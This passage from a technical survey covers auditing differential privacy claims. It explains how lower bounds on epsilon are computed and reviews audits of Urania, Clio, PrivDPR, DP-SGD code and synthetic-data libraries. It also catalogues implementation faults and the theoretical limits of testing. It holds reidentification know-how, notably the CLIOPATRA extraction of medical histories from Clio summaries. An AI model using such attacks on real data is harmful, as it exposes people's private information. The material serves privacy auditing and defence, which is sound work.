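An AUC can also hide serious leaks, because it averages over all thresholds. If a system copied the sensitive conversation into its output in 6% of runs and revealed nothing in the others, its AUC would be 0.53.

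The test also couldn't have refuted the claim. An epsilon of 21 allows the odds to change by a factor of 1.3 billion, and the corresponding limit on the AUC is practically 1. Even a perfect attacker would need about 5 billion runs on each dataset to demonstrate a violation. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote the conversations casually and that a more sophisticated experiment might do better against either pipeline.

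### What a stronger audit of Urania would need

The attack should first work reliably on the unprotected pipeline, or on Urania with the noise switched off. The similarity score is a poor choice because Urania's summaries are so general. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether the assistant speaks Russian, and the conversation ends up under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". A better attacker would look for particular keywords in the summaries, or train a classifier on them.

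The auditor can design the conversations around those keywords. In an attribute swap, the target could ask about one of two illnesses that are both on the keyword list, while no other conversation in the group mentions either. The group has to pass the size threshold. Since Urania's claim uses the add/remove relation, the limit for this swap is twice the claimed epsilon. A second pair of datasets could test membership, using a group that falls just below the threshold without the target.

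Another pair of datasets should test the sampling step. Urania counts keywords in a sample of at most m conversations from each group. If a group has exactly m conversations, adding one can push another out of the sample and change up to ten keyword counts instead of five. Urania scales its noise for five changes, and its proof doesn't appear to cover this case.

The audit also needs a smaller epsilon. The strictest setting in the paper has a total epsilon of 5: 2 for clustering and 1 each for the group sizes, the keyword counts and the keyword list. Even a perfect attacker would need about 550 runs per dataset to refute a claim of 5 in a membership test. The developers could do many more, because each conversation's embedding and keyword choices don't depend on the other conversations, so they could compute these once and repeat only the random steps. An outsider would have to repeat the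 whole process for every run.

### Clio and claims without an epsilon

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) presents the system that Anthropic uses to study conversations with its assistant Claude. The system relies on several layers of informal protection. A language model describes each conversation, with instructions to leave out personal details. Clio then groups the descriptions, drops small groups and has a language model summarise the rest. Another language model rates how well each summary protects privacy, and Clio removes those with low ratings.

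*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) attacked a local copy of Clio. The targets were 100 synthetic medical chats mixed with real chats from a public dataset. The paper's headline figure is that an attacker who knew the target's age, gender and one symptom extracted the medical history in up to 65% of cases, but the detailed results range from 39% with Claude models to 81% with Qwen models. Guessing from the known facts alone succeeded in 22% of cases. In a further test, the privacy rating didn't flag any of the 163 summaries from which the attacker had confidently extracted the disease.

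The attack is less effective on larger datasets. With 100,000 chats and Claude models, even an attacker that knew five symptoms answered for only 2% of targets, but all of these answers were correct.

This is strong evidence that Clio can leak, but it can't contradict a differential privacy claim, because Anthropic doesn't claim an epsilon. An auditor could still run Clio with and without a conversation and calculate a lower bound on epsilon of, say, 4, which would describe how much Clio leaks.

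Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* describes testing to confirm that Clio's outputs contain no identifiable private information. A single leak can contradict this verbal claim, but people can disagree about what counts as a leak. Clio's instructions to its language models mention names, locations and phone numbers, but not ages or illnesses. Annamalai and colleagues argue that the claim covers more than the examples listed.

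People can also disagree about which attackers an audit should consider. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* reports an additional privacy audit of the data it shared with outside researchers through Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. According to Annamalai and colleagues, the auditors couldn't reidentify any users, but the audit didn't consider researchers or their acquaintances adding their own conversations. Differential privacy avoids this dispute because its guarantee holds even if the attacker wrote every other conversation.

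Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on a version of Urania. When the attacker gave an answer, it was right 15% to 51% of the time at epsilon = 25, depending on the language model, and 58% to 100% of the time at epsilon = 50. Against Clio, it was always right. This is better evidence about Urania's practical protection than the original leakage test, because the attack works on an unprotected system. But it doesn't test the guarantee either, since epsilon = 25 would allow an attacker to be nearly certain.

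### True disclosures and chance matches

A phone number in a synthetic email may belong to a real person even if the generator never saw that person's data. In *Phantoms and Disclosures*, Amin, Das and colleagues (2026) use a control group to separate such chance matches from true disclosures. They assign each original record to one of two groups by a fair coin toss and give the generator only one group. They then search the synthetic text for details that occur in exactly one original record, and count how many match records in each group.

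| Synthetic text | Matching personal details | From the training half | From the held-out half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance records, model fine-tuned without privacy | 763 | 492 | 271 |
| Finance records, model fine-tuned with epsilon = 10 | 26 | 15 | 11 |
| Postings, rewritten by a language model | 121 | 116 | 5 |

In the first row, training on the held-out records can't have caused their 271 matches. Since the coin made the halves comparable, about 271 of the 492 training matches would probably have occurred by chance too. Therefore, only about 220 of the 763 matches are evidence of leakage.

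The lower bound on epsilon is calculated as in a one-run audit, with each match counted as a guess that the record was in the training half. Amin and colleagues obtained a bound of 0.65 for the first row and 2.30 for the third, although they had told the language model to leave out personal information when rewriting the postings. For the model trained with differential privacy, the bound was zero for every kind of match. But the highest bound for the models without protection was 3.24, so this test was too weak to refute a claim that epsilon is 10.

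Matches from the same record aren't independent, because one copied passage contains many overlapping word sequences. In a set of rewritten newspaper comments, 1,358 of 1,368 matching sequences came from the training half, but the test still found no significant leakage. A few records could account for most of those matches.

Comparing embeddings gave a lower bound of 5.28 for the same comments, while counting people with matching word sequences gave 0.65. The language model had kept the meaning of many comments but changed their wording.

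The method needs only one run, but the split must be controlled by someone, who can be the data owner or an auditor who submits invented records. Amin and colleagues treat the effect of a small delta as negligible. An auditor testing a claim with a positive delta should instead use the correction for one-run audits, which grows with the number of targets.

### Audits of subgroups

Averaging the risk over randomly chosen records can hide a high risk for unusual ones. Sun and colleagues therefore drew their targets from a chosen group, such as records with unusual content or rare labels. For each setting, they generated 100 synthetic datasets, some of them from input that included a target record. They tested three generators on clinical notes, posts about drug side effects, financial news and EU legal documents.

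For a model fine-tuned without privacy, the best score reached an AUC of 0.79 to 0.83 on three of the four datasets. It identified 34% to 61% of the records that were in the data, with a false-positive rate of at most 5%. An attack that combined scores without using the evaluation data still reached 0.76 to 0.79, so selecting the best score doesn't explain this result.

With differential privacy, the AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.65 for epsilons from 0.5 to 4. Sun and colleagues conclude that some leakage remains at every epsilon. However, these figures are for the best of 32 scores on the same runs. With only 100 releases, the best score could easily reach about 0.6 even if the synthetic text revealed nothing. Their confidence intervals account only for the choice of comparison records, not for this uncertainty.

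They also report that, under differential privacy, a tenth of the records account for about 40% of the remaining leakage. This isn't convincing either, because they could score only 19 to 36 records in each group, and pure noise would give the top tenth a share of just over 40%. Noise would also explain why the most exposed records changed from one setting to another and why no characteristic of a record predicted its risk well.

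Sun and colleagues provide better evidence because they compared unusual and random records directly, putting both in the same pool and testing them against the same comparison records. For legal documents and a model without differential privacy, the attacker recognised 50% of the unusual records but only 12% of the random ones, at a false-positive rate of 5%. For posts about drug side effects at epsilon = 4, the AUC was 0.13 higher for unusual records than for random ones, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.24.

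### Users with many records

*Private Evolution* generates text without training a model on private data. A server sends users a list of candidate texts, and each user's device votes for the candidates closest to that user's records. The server receives only the vote totals with noise added. It keeps the most popular candidates, uses a language model to write similar ones, and repeats. Because the method caps each user's total influence, the differential privacy guarantee covers all of a user's records together.

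Aketi and colleagues audited this guarantee with targets who each had 64 records. They replaced 64 of the 8,192 candidates with texts meant to attract the target's votes, and tested whether the noisy totals revealed that the target was among the eligible users. As in normal operation, each eligible user took part in a round with 10% probability. The proven epsilon was 1.695 at delta = 0.00001.

The best attack against real users relied on paraphrases of the target's records that few other users would vote for. It gave lower bounds of 0.56 on Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses and 0.68 on tweets. The bounds were 1.11 and 1.09 for invented users whose records were random strings, because nobody else votes for a random string, which makes the target's votes easier to detect.

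The remaining gap to 1.695 doesn't show that the mechanism is safer than has been proved. With a million trials for each case and the confidence limits that Aketi and colleagues used, even the best possible attacker would typically get a bound of about 1.0. They reported the highest of five results, which for that attacker would typically be about 1.1.

The lower bounds for real users don't show that ordinary text is safe either. The bound for tweets rose from 0.68 to 0.93 when the candidates more closely resembled the users' own writing.

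A million trials were feasible because each one simulated only the votes and the noise, without generating any text. The auditor therefore saw more than a customer, who receives only the finished text. That text is post-processed from the noisy votes, so it can't reveal more than they do and may reveal much less.

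## When the bound exceeds the claim: violations found and their causes

Audits of tabular generators, private training methods and a graph release method have repeatedly produced lower bounds above the claimed epsilon, in some cases with only a few hundred runs. None of the audits of text systems produced such a bound.

### What a violation proves

In the running example, the lower bound of 1.70 from a single pair of datasets refutes the replace-one claim of epsilon = 1.

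The result applies to one implementation, with the version and settings that the auditor ran. The algorithm may still be correct on paper, and the true epsilon may be much larger than 1.70. The 95% confidence level means that a service whose claim is true would fail at most 5% of such audits, not that this claim has a 95% chance of being false.

### Checks before an announcement

A surprising bound may be due to a mistake in the audit. Before announcing a violation, the auditor should confirm that:

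- the two datasets are neighbours under the claimed relation (an attribute swap can leak up to twice the claimed epsilon under add/remove)
- the formula uses the vendor's delta, and the vendor's claim covers the settings tested
- both files went in with identical public inputs
- every run had fresh randomness, and no run behind the bound helped to choose the pair, the attacker or the threshold

The auditor should then repeat the final test on new runs. If a mechanism satisfies its privacy claim, two independent tests at 95% confidence will both raise a false alarm in at most 1 in 400 cases.

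A negative control can reveal errors that a repeat misses because both tests share them, such as a script that passes a different income range for each file. The auditor runs the whole audit, with the same scripts, on a mechanism known to satisfy the claim. For the counting service, this takes a few lines of code that add Laplace noise of scale 1 to the count. The bound should typically be around 0.81. If it keeps exceeding 1, the fault is in the audit. For a complicated generator, the auditor may have no correct version to compare with, but a simple substitute with the same input and output formats will still test the scripts.

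### The audit of PrivDPR

PrivDPR publishes artificial graphs, which are networks of nodes joined by edges. It trains a neural network to approximate each node's PageRank, a measure of how central the node is, and adds noise during training. It then samples the edges of an artificial graph from the trained model. Two graphs are neighbours if they have the same nodes and differ only in the edges of one node. In a social network, the privacy claim therefore covers all of a person's connections together.

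This is hard to achieve without destroying the data, because one person may have thousands of connections. PrivDPR appeared to preserve far more of the data than other methods with the same kind of guarantee, so D'Silva and colleagues audited its published code in October 2026. They kept the original settings, with a claimed epsilon of 0.1 and delta of 0.00001.

At this epsilon, an outcome can be at most about 10.5% more likely with one graph than with its neighbour, so a moderate difference is enough to refute the claim. For example, with 200 test runs on each graph, it would be enough for the number of edges to exceed some threshold in 60% of the outputs from one graph and 35% of those from the other.

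The first counterexample was a star, a graph in which one central node is connected to all the others. Its neighbour was the same graph without those edges. PrivDPR consistently returned a graph with no edges for the neighbour, but not for the star. Someone could object that nobody publishes an empty graph, so D'Silva and colleagues built four more pairs that rule out such objections, and took two from real networks.

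| Pair | Edges in the first graph | Edges in its neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| A: star with 999 outer nodes and one extra edge, so neither graph is empty | 1,000 | 1 |
| B: the same star joined to a random graph, so less than 10% of the edges change | 26,099 | 25,100 |
| C: star with a second hub, so both graphs are connected | 1,999 | 1,000 |
| D: C joined to a random graph | 27,007 | 25,952 |
| Retweet network | 10,324 | 1,111 |
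| Anybeat, a music-based social network | 67,053 | 58,348 |

For the real networks, they removed every edge of the most connected node. They used 200 runs to choose a threshold for each of several statistics, then 200 new runs to calculate the bounds, with 99% confidence for each test. With the number of edges as the statistic, the lower bound exceeded 0.1 for all six pairs.

The 99% confidence level applies to each test separately, so one false alarm among many pairs and statistics wouldn't be surprising. But if PrivDPR were sound and the runs were independent, the probability of a false alarm on all six pairs with a given statistic would be at most 0.01^6, or one in a trillion.

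Two other statistics did not reveal the violation. The highest PageRank score was inconclusive on pair B, as was the maximum degree (the highest number of edges at any one node) on Anybeat. The second result is surprising because removing the hub's edges lowers the maximum degree of the Anybeat input from 8,705 to 2,719, which is the most obvious difference between the inputs. PrivDPR evidently doesn't preserve this difference in its output.

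D'Silva and colleagues don't identify the cause. The empty outputs suggest that the number of edges in the output follows the number in the input too closely. If the code uses the exact number of edges to build the artificial graph, that alone would invalidate the privacy claim, since one node can change this number by thousands. They also had to convert the code to a newer version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. They used the official conversion tool and report that it didn't alter the algorithm, but repeating the audit with the original version would test whether the conversion caused the violation.

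### Earlier cases

*Backpropagation Clipping for Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Stevens, Ngong and colleagues, 2022) introduced a training method that also attracted auditors because of its good results. The method limits each training example's influence separately in every layer of a neural network. The published code trained a model to recognise handwritten digits with 98.9% accuracy at a claimed epsilon of 0.21 and a delta of 0.00001, about 30 times better than the state of the art.

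Florian Tramèr and five colleagues at Google describe their audit of this code in *Debugging Differential Privacy*. They gave 25 test images wrong labels, trained 1,000 models with each, and kept the image that gave the highest bound. They also drew a checkerboard pattern in its corner to make it stand out. They used another 2,000 models to choose a threshold for the loss on this image. They then discarded these models and trained 100,000 new ones with the image and 100,000 without it.

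The loss was below the threshold for 4,922 models trained with the image and 174 trained without it. These counts give a lower limit of 4.49% on the true-positive rate and an upper limit of 0.27% on the false-positive rate, so epsilon is at least 2.79, with an error probability below one in ten billion. Training 1,000 models, which takes about eight hours on one GPU, would have been enough to refute the claim at 99% confidence.

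The violation occurred because the training code divided by the batch size, 4,096, twice. The code averages the loss over a batch, so each example's contribution is already divided by 4,096 when the code limits its size. It then also divided the sensitivity by 4,096, which made the noise 4,096 times too small. Two earlier implementations of private training had very similar errors.

In 2024 Annamalai and colleagues audited two implementations each of PrivBayes, MST and the neural-network generator DPWGAN. They found violations in all six except the NIST competition version of MST. Four implementations failed even on samples of 1,000 real records, at claimed epsilons of 1 and 4, because they read the permitted values from the data.

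An attack based on counting queries detected this fault in all 16 experiments on these four implementations. The distance between the target and the closest synthetic record, which many companies use as a privacy measure, revealed it in only seven. In the other nine, the distance measure did little better than guessing, while the counting queries achieved an AUC of at least 0.95.

The version of DPWGAN from the NIST competition had passed an expert review of its code and proof. It failed the audit only with a batch size of 1 and a small claimed epsilon. When epsilon is below 0.7, the program uses the exact number of records to decide when to stop training, so it trains for a different number of steps on each of the two datasets. Annamalai and colleagues report a bound of 35.8 for a claimed epsilon of 0.1, but they got it by converting mu to epsilon, which isn't justified for this kind of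 fault. With about 1,000 test runs per dataset, the direct formula can't give a bound above 5.6, though even that would easily refute the claim.

*The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN* (Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024) audited six implementations of PATE-GAN, another popular generator. Like PATE-FM, it combines the votes of several "teacher" models with added noise. In PATE-GAN, the teachers vote on whether an artificial record looks real, and the generator learns only from the noisy votes. The auditors ran each implementation 1,000 times on each dataset and kept 400 of those runs for the final test, so no bound could exceed 4.7. All six violated the claimed epsilon of 1, both on a tiny artificial dataset and on a real medical dataset with a real record as the target.

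The auditors list 19 privacy violations in the code, but two, in the versions from Borealis AI and SmartNoise, make the program overestimate its privacy loss, which wastes privacy budget rather than exceeding it. This overestimate is the only fault they found in SmartNoise's version, so it can't explain the leak that the black-box audit detected there. They suspect the cause may be differences between PATE-GAN and the older method whose proof it adapts.

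### Causes and how they look from outside

| Cause | Typical sign in a black-box audit |
|---|---|
| Software reads value ranges, categories or record counts from the data | The attack is almost perfect for a target with an extreme or unique value, and much weaker if both files contain the same values |
| Underestimated sensitivity | The bound is too high for some targets, often extreme ones, but not for others |
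| Misscaled noise | The measured epsilon is too high by a similar factor for many targets |
| Wrong budget accounting | The excess grows with the number of columns, releases or training steps |
| Reused random seed | Repeated requests return identical outputs |
| Floating-point leak | The attack works on the full output but fails after rounding |
| False proof | A new implementation written from the published description also fails |

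These signs suggest a cause but don't prove it. For example, if a program underestimates the sensitivity by the same factor for every record, the result looks exactly like misscaled noise.

Many examples come from the grey-box study that Cebere and colleagues published in February 2026. They report 13 violations in 12 open-source libraries. Their summary table marks 12 faults across eight of the libraries, and one of these faults makes the accounting too cautious. The true number of faults may well be higher, because they stopped auditing each implementation after finding one.

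Some violations occur because the software reads information directly from the private data. The generator library dpmm sets the upper limit of each column's range to the highest value in the data unless the user supplies a limit. IBM's Diffprivlib takes its list of possible classes from the training data, so the list reveals the presence of anyone who is the only member of their class. Opacus, Meta's training library, uses the exact number of records, although that number is itself private under the library's add/remove claim.

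Some violations occur because a library underestimates sensitivity. SmartNoise clips extreme values but then mistakenly computes the covariance matrix from the original data. Diffprivlib's linear regression calculates one of its sensitivities from only the lower end of a column's range. If the range starts at zero, that sensitivity can be zero, and the program adds no noise to the corresponding term. JAM, a generator in the Private-PGM library, scores its options by the difference between two errors. One person can change each error by 2, in opposite directions, so the sensitivity is 4, but the library uses a smaller value. The original research code had the correct value.

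Some violations come from misscaled noise. One version of PATE-GAN uses a noise scale of λ where it should use 1/λ. In Synthcity's version of PrivBayes, the noise disappears when one setting equals the number of columns. An early version of PrivBayes in the DataSynthesizer library leaked about twice the claimed epsilon. With access to the fitted model, Annamalai and colleagues measured an epsilon of 2.03 for a claimed 1 and 3.92 for a claimed 2. At a claimed 10, they had too few runs to detect the fault.

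The synthetic data engine from MOSTLY AI can undercount its privacy budget. It can apply two differentially private steps to the same numerical column, each using the column's full epsilon, but it counts only one of them. The true epsilon for that column is then twice the reported value.

Floating-point arithmetic can leak private data because computers store numbers with limited precision. When a program adds noise to a count of 100, it may be able to produce a number that it could never produce from 101, and that output reveals the true count. A classifier that looks only at the size of the number will miss this, so the auditor has to keep every digit and give the classifier features that describe the last digits. Ganev and colleagues mention an earlier audit by Lokna and colleagues that found floating-point faults in MST and AIM.

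A privacy proof can be correct but cover a different mechanism from the one the software runs. DP-SGD adds noise to the sum of the gradients in a batch, and the usual proof covers this noisy sum. Many programs then divide it by the expected batch size, which depends on the number of records. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* shows that this division can reveal whether someone is in the data. With four records instead of five, the noise in each parameter is 25% larger. This difference is hard to detect in a single parameter, but an attacker with 20,000 parameters can measure the noise level to within about 0.5%.

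Measured leakage exceeded the claimed guarantee in all four published training methods the paper tested. The tests used datasets of four and five records and measured leakage from single training updates, not finished models. For 60,000 records, the paper relies on calculations, which still give a noticeably weaker guarantee than claimed for three of the four methods. A replace-one claim avoids the problem with the expected batch size because the two datasets being compared have the same number of records.

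### Faults that black-box tests miss or can't locate

Some faults appear only with particular inputs. The covariance error in SmartNoise does harm only when the data contain values outside the declared range. MOSTLY AI's double spending requires a numerical column with few distinct values. An outsider who doesn't know about these conditions may never create them. It makes sense for test datasets to include extreme values, columns with few distinct values, ranges that start at zero, infinities and missing values. Cebere and colleagues found that infinities and missing values caused problems in most of the implementations they tested with them.

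Other faults affect only a small part of a long program. Suppose a generator with a claimed epsilon of 1 uses a tenth of it to choose which columns to count, and an error halves the noise in that step. The true epsilon is then 1.1. If the output were as easy to attack as the counting service's, the auditor would need about 4,000 runs per dataset for an even chance of refuting the claim. A real generator would probably require many more, because the later steps add more noise and the attacker sees only the finished records.

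Synthcity's PrivBayes also leaks information when it decides whether to keep a result. The program makes a private choice with the correct amount of noise, then keeps or discards the result by comparing an exact, unprotected value with a threshold. This comparison affects the output only when the value is close to the threshold, so most pairs of datasets won't reveal the leak. The grey-box tool detects the leak because the program takes different paths on the two datasets.

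The first public version of PATE-GAN had six of the 19 listed faults, and a black-box audit can't show which of them caused its high bound. An auditor can narrow down the cause by ruling out one possible cause at a time. If the violation persists when both files have the same ranges and categories, the auditor can then vary the claimed epsilon, followed by the number of columns or releases. A vendor with access to the code can usually find the fault much faster, so a good report includes the pair of datasets and a script that reproduces the result.

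### What happened after the reports

Stevens and colleagues accepted the finding about their training method and began to correct the noise, a change that considerably lowers the model's accuracy. Others were slower to respond. DataSynthesizer still read ranges from the data in May 2024, although this had been public since 2022. By then, the company Hazy had added a warning to its version of PrivBayes, but Synthcity's latest release still had both faults reported in its DPWGAN. Ganev and colleagues reported the PATE-GAN faults in June 2024, along with the relevant lines of code and possible fixes. None of the six implementations had been fixed by February 2025.

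In 2022, a user reported the problem with the number of records in Opacus. On a small dataset, the library calculated an epsilon of about 1.2, while an audit measured about 2.5. The problem was still present when Cebere and colleagues examined the library for their 2026 study.

The same study found no faults in the Private-PGM and OpenDP versions of MST and AIM, and the 2026 black-box and white-box audit of these two generators came close to the theoretical limit without exceeding it. But a clean result applies only to the version tested. JAM's sensitivity was correct until someone moved the code to a new library, so developers should keep the dataset pairs that have exposed faults and rerun the audit after every major change.

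## When the bound falls below the claim: reasons and limits

If an auditor runs a generator 100 times on each of two files and the attacker never makes a mistake, the lower bound on epsilon is 3.3. This is far below the claimed 8, so the audit hasn't refuted the claim. But 3.3 is the highest bound that 100 runs per file can give, even if the generator publishes its input unchanged.

A lower bound puts no upper limit on epsilon, so a low one doesn't prove that the mechanism is private. It can have several causes, each with its own test. The auditor may have done too few runs, used a weak attacker or chosen a pair of datasets that reveals little, and any of these can hide a real violation. The mechanism may also leak less than the claimed epsilon allows, either because the release hides steps that the proof treats as public or because the proof is loose.

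### Too few runs

The ceiling only matters when the attacker is nearly perfect. It is more useful to compare the measured bound with the one that the best possible attacker would typically get, with the same number of runs, from a mechanism that leaks exactly as much as the claim allows. For the counting service, with a claim of epsilon = 1 and 1,000 runs per file, that bound is 0.81. An auditor who measures 0.8 needs more runs, because a better attacker would add little, but one who measures 0.2 should look for a cause other than the number of runs.

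In a 2024 audit, Annamalai and De Cristofaro fine-tuned the last layer of an image model on CIFAR-10 photographs, training 500 models with a target record and 500 without it. The highest bound from five repetitions exceeded the proven epsilon when that epsilon was 1, 2 or 4, which they attributed to sampling variation. The table shows the average bounds that Dorseuil and colleagues got when they repeated the experiment, before and after correcting for selection bias. The last column gives the typical bound for a perfect attacker with the same number of models and a threshold fixed in advance. That bound follows from the Gaussian trade-off curve, which applies here because every training step used all the data.

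| Proven epsilon (delta = 0.00001) | Uncorrected bound | Corrected bound | Perfect attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1.52 | 1.01 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 3.47 | 2.74 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 9.14 | 8.06 | 8.4 |

The corrected bounds are about as high as 500 models per dataset allow. Even the best possible attack would have produced a bound close to the 0.16 found for a proven epsilon of 1, so the gap between the two values is not evidence of a large safety margin.

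### A weak attacker

Checking that the attack succeeds without noise catches broken scripts and useless features, but an attack can pass this check and still fail once noise is added. For example, an attacker that answers "has the condition" only if the counting service publishes exactly 101 is always right without noise. With Laplace noise, the service practically never publishes exactly 101, so the attacker always answers "does not have the condition" and the bound is zero.

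A better control is a mechanism with noise and a known epsilon. The auditor builds one with the same output format as the real service, trains the attacker on its outputs in the same way, and compares the resulting bound with the known epsilon. It helps to build two versions, one that exactly meets the claim and one with a deliberate fault, such as half the required noise.

Repeating the control shows how often the audit would detect such a fault. When the counting service adds half the required noise, an audit with 100 test runs per file detects the fault about six times in ten, and one with 1,000 runs per file almost always does. An auditor who found nothing with 1,000 runs can therefore report, in addition to the bound, that the noise is probably not half what it should be, at least for this pair of files.

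The control has to resemble the real service, because an attacker that does well on a noisy count may still fail on a synthetic dataset of 50 rows. For a closed generator, the best available substitute is often an open-source generator of the same type, run at twice the claimed epsilon.

### A pair of datasets that reveals little

If the auditor has a copy of the mechanism and can switch off its noise, one run on each dataset shows how far the target moves the output. The auditor compares this change with the largest change that the noise is meant to hide. With Laplace noise, the first change divided by the second is the largest share of the true epsilon that this pair of datasets can reveal.

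An audit of a trained model depends on the starting parameters as well as the pair of datasets. DP-SGD's privacy proof holds for any starting parameters, so an auditor who can set them can choose the worst case. Annamalai and De Cristofaro first trained a model without privacy on half of the available images, then started private training on the other half from that model's parameters. The model already fitted ordinary images well, so their gradients were small and the gradient of an unusual target stood out. On MNIST, five rounds of non-private training reduced the average size of the clipped gradients from 1.00 to 0.51.

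At a proven epsilon of 10, changing only the starting parameters, from random to prepared, raised the average bound from 3.41 to 6.48. On CIFAR-10, the same change raised it from 0.69 to 4.96. An auditor who had tried only the random start on CIFAR-10 might have concluded that the training was more than ten times as private as the proof guaranteed.

These figures come from 100 models per dataset, and nobody has recomputed them with a valid choice of threshold. With a threshold fixed in advance, a perfect attacker with 100 models would typically get a bound of about 6.3 at a proven epsilon of 10, and zero at a proven epsilon of 1. The MNIST audit was therefore close to the limit set by its number of models, so the gap between 6.48 and 10 isn't evidence of a loose proof.

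The number of training images and the limit on each image's gradient also affect the bound. With only 100 training images, the bounds at a proven epsilon of 10 were 7.41 for MNIST and 7.01 for CIFAR-10. Raising the gradient limit from 1 to 10 loosened the audits, because the noise grows with the limit and the gradients were already well below it. An outsider can use these methods if the service lets customers supply a pre-trained model, as some fine-tuning services may.

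### Steps that the release hides

Suppose a service computes ten noisy counts at epsilon = 0.1 each and publishes only one of them. Its accounting software adds up all ten and reports epsilon = 1. That claim is true, but it covers all ten counts, and an outsider who sees only one can never measure more than 0.1, however good the attack is.

The usual privacy proof for DP-SGD assumes that the attacker sees the model after every training step, while a customer sees only the final model. To find out whether this explains a low bound, the auditor can train a copy and also give the attacker the intermediate models. If the bound rises sharply, hiding those models was protecting the target.

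Hiding the intermediate states of training sometimes protects very little. Cebere, Bellet and Papernot audited a small network using only its first and last states, after inserting an artificial gradient at each of 250 steps. The gradient always pushed the same parameter, so its effect built up during training and was still visible at the end. The corrected bounds from Dorseuil and colleagues are 3.01 for a proven epsilon of 4, 6.60 for 8 and 9.86 for 12.

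A customer who can only submit records has no such tool. Hiding the intermediate steps provably improves privacy for smooth, strongly convex loss functions, but for general loss functions it sometimes doesn't help at all. Annamalai and De Cristofaro left open whether a black-box audit can come close to the proven epsilon for realistic models when each step uses a random sample of the data.

### A loose proof

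Tighter privacy accounting can close the gap between the claimed epsilon and the audit's lower bound without any change to the mechanism or the attack. In *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, Ganev, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026) recalculated epsilon for a pipeline of 64 private selection steps. Their epsilon was 5.6% lower than the standard method's when the pipeline used all the data, and 66.7% lower when it used a random sample of one record in 64. In the second case, even a perfect audit could have reached only a third of the old epsilon.

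They also used the new accounting to audit AIM in full. AIM repeatedly selects the combination of columns that its current model fits worst, adds Gaussian noise to the counts for that combination, and updates the model, until the privacy budget runs out. The earlier audit of MST and AIM skipped the selection step by fixing the columns in advance. The October 2026 version, AIM-GDP, tracks the budget for both selecting and counting in terms of mu.

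The auditors ran the complete generator 10,000 times, with the same pair of datasets, type of classifier and split of the runs as in the earlier audit. The black-box attacker used features of the synthetic rows, the white-box attacker used the generator's internal noisy measurements, and a combined attacker used both.

Comparing these attackers helps locate a gap. The generator computes the rows from its internal measurements, so the rows can't contain more information about the target than the measurements do. If the white-box attacker does much better than the black-box one, either the final sampling obscures the target's effect or the black-box attacker's features don't capture it. If the combined attacker beats the white-box one, the white-box attacker's classifier isn't using the measurements as well as it could.

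The audit gave a lower bound on mu of 0.50, and the proven value is 0.53. The two are comparable because the claim is also stated in mu. With about 2,000 test runs per dataset, even a perfect attacker would typically get a bound of only about 0.48. The gap of 0.03 is therefore too small to be evidence that the proof is loose, although Ganev and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis would be tighter if AIM used only Gaussian noise.

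A close result like this doesn't verify every part of the generator. By default, AIM-GDP spends about 90% of its budget on the noisy counts, which alone would allow a mu of 0.53 × √0.9, or about 0.50. The result is also compatible with a selection step that leaks nothing for this pair of datasets, so it provides little evidence about whether selection would be private for other data.

If a white-box attack with many runs and a carefully chosen pair of neighboring datasets still gives a bound well below the claim, the proof behind the claim is probably loose. Only a tighter proof can confirm this, because another attack or pair might still give a bound close to the claim.

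### What no number of runs can settle

Gilbert and McMillan (2018), in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, studied how many runs a test would need to tell whether any given mechanism is private. They required only that the test be right at least two times in three, and let it ignore violations smaller than a chosen size α.

Verifying a privacy claim is at least as hard as breaking it. Suppose a test of the claim needs r outputs from each dataset, and a mechanism violates the claim by more than α on neighbouring datasets D and D′. An attacker receives r outputs and wants to know whether they came from D or D′. The attacker generates r more outputs from D and gives both sets to the test. If the unknown outputs also came from D, the two sets have the same distribution and the test usually passes them. If they came from D′, the test usually fails them. The attacker can therefore use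 the test to distinguish D from D′ with at most r unknown outputs.

Gilbert and McMillan conclude that an easily verified guarantee can't be strong. If a few hundred runs are enough to rule out every violation, then a few hundred outputs must be enough to break any mechanism that narrowly violates the claim. This is less of a problem for people in the data than it seems, because a hospital that publishes one report gives an attacker only one output, while an auditor can get hundreds by rerunning the service on invented data.

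They also derived limits on the number of runs per dataset for mechanisms with n possible outputs. The table omits constant factors and the dependence on epsilon. The violation size α is measured in epsilon in the first row and in delta in the second, and β is the probability of the least likely output.

| Claim | No information about the mechanism | Full but untrusted description |
|---|---|---|
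| delta = 0 | No finite number is enough | At least 1/(βα²), at most ln(n)/(α²β²) |
| delta above 0 | At least about n and at least 1/α², at most n/α² | At most √n/α² |

With delta = 0, rare outputs make the test impossible. If an output has a probability of one in a billion under one dataset and zero under the other, epsilon is infinite, but a million runs will almost certainly miss it. For any fixed number of runs, there is a mechanism whose revealing output is too rare to be likely to appear. Knowing which statistic the service computes doesn't help, because the rare output hardly changes the average.

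With a positive delta, the test can ignore outputs that are rare enough, but it still needs many runs. For a service with 1,000 possible outputs, the formula n/α² gives about 10 million runs to detect an excess of 0.01 in delta. Detecting an excess of 0.00001, about the size of a typical delta, takes at least 1/α² runs, which is 10 billion.

With a full description of the output probabilities, even one the auditor doesn't trust, the audit needs about 300,000 runs instead of the 10 million. The auditor calculates whether the described mechanism is private, then uses the runs only to check that the real outputs match the description, which takes fewer samples than learning an unknown distribution.

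Gorla, Jalouzot and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy* that, when delta = 0, no method that eventually stops can guarantee an estimate of epsilon for every mechanism, whatever precision and confidence level are chosen. This holds even for a single pair of inputs and mechanisms with only two possible outputs. It also holds when the number of samples is unlimited and the method uses the results so far to decide whether to continue.

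The two results rule out a black-box test that catches every fault, but neither invalidates the lower bounds in earlier sections. A lower bound, unlike an estimate, can be far below the true value and still be correct. Audits refute claims with a few hundred runs because many real faults are large and affect common outputs.

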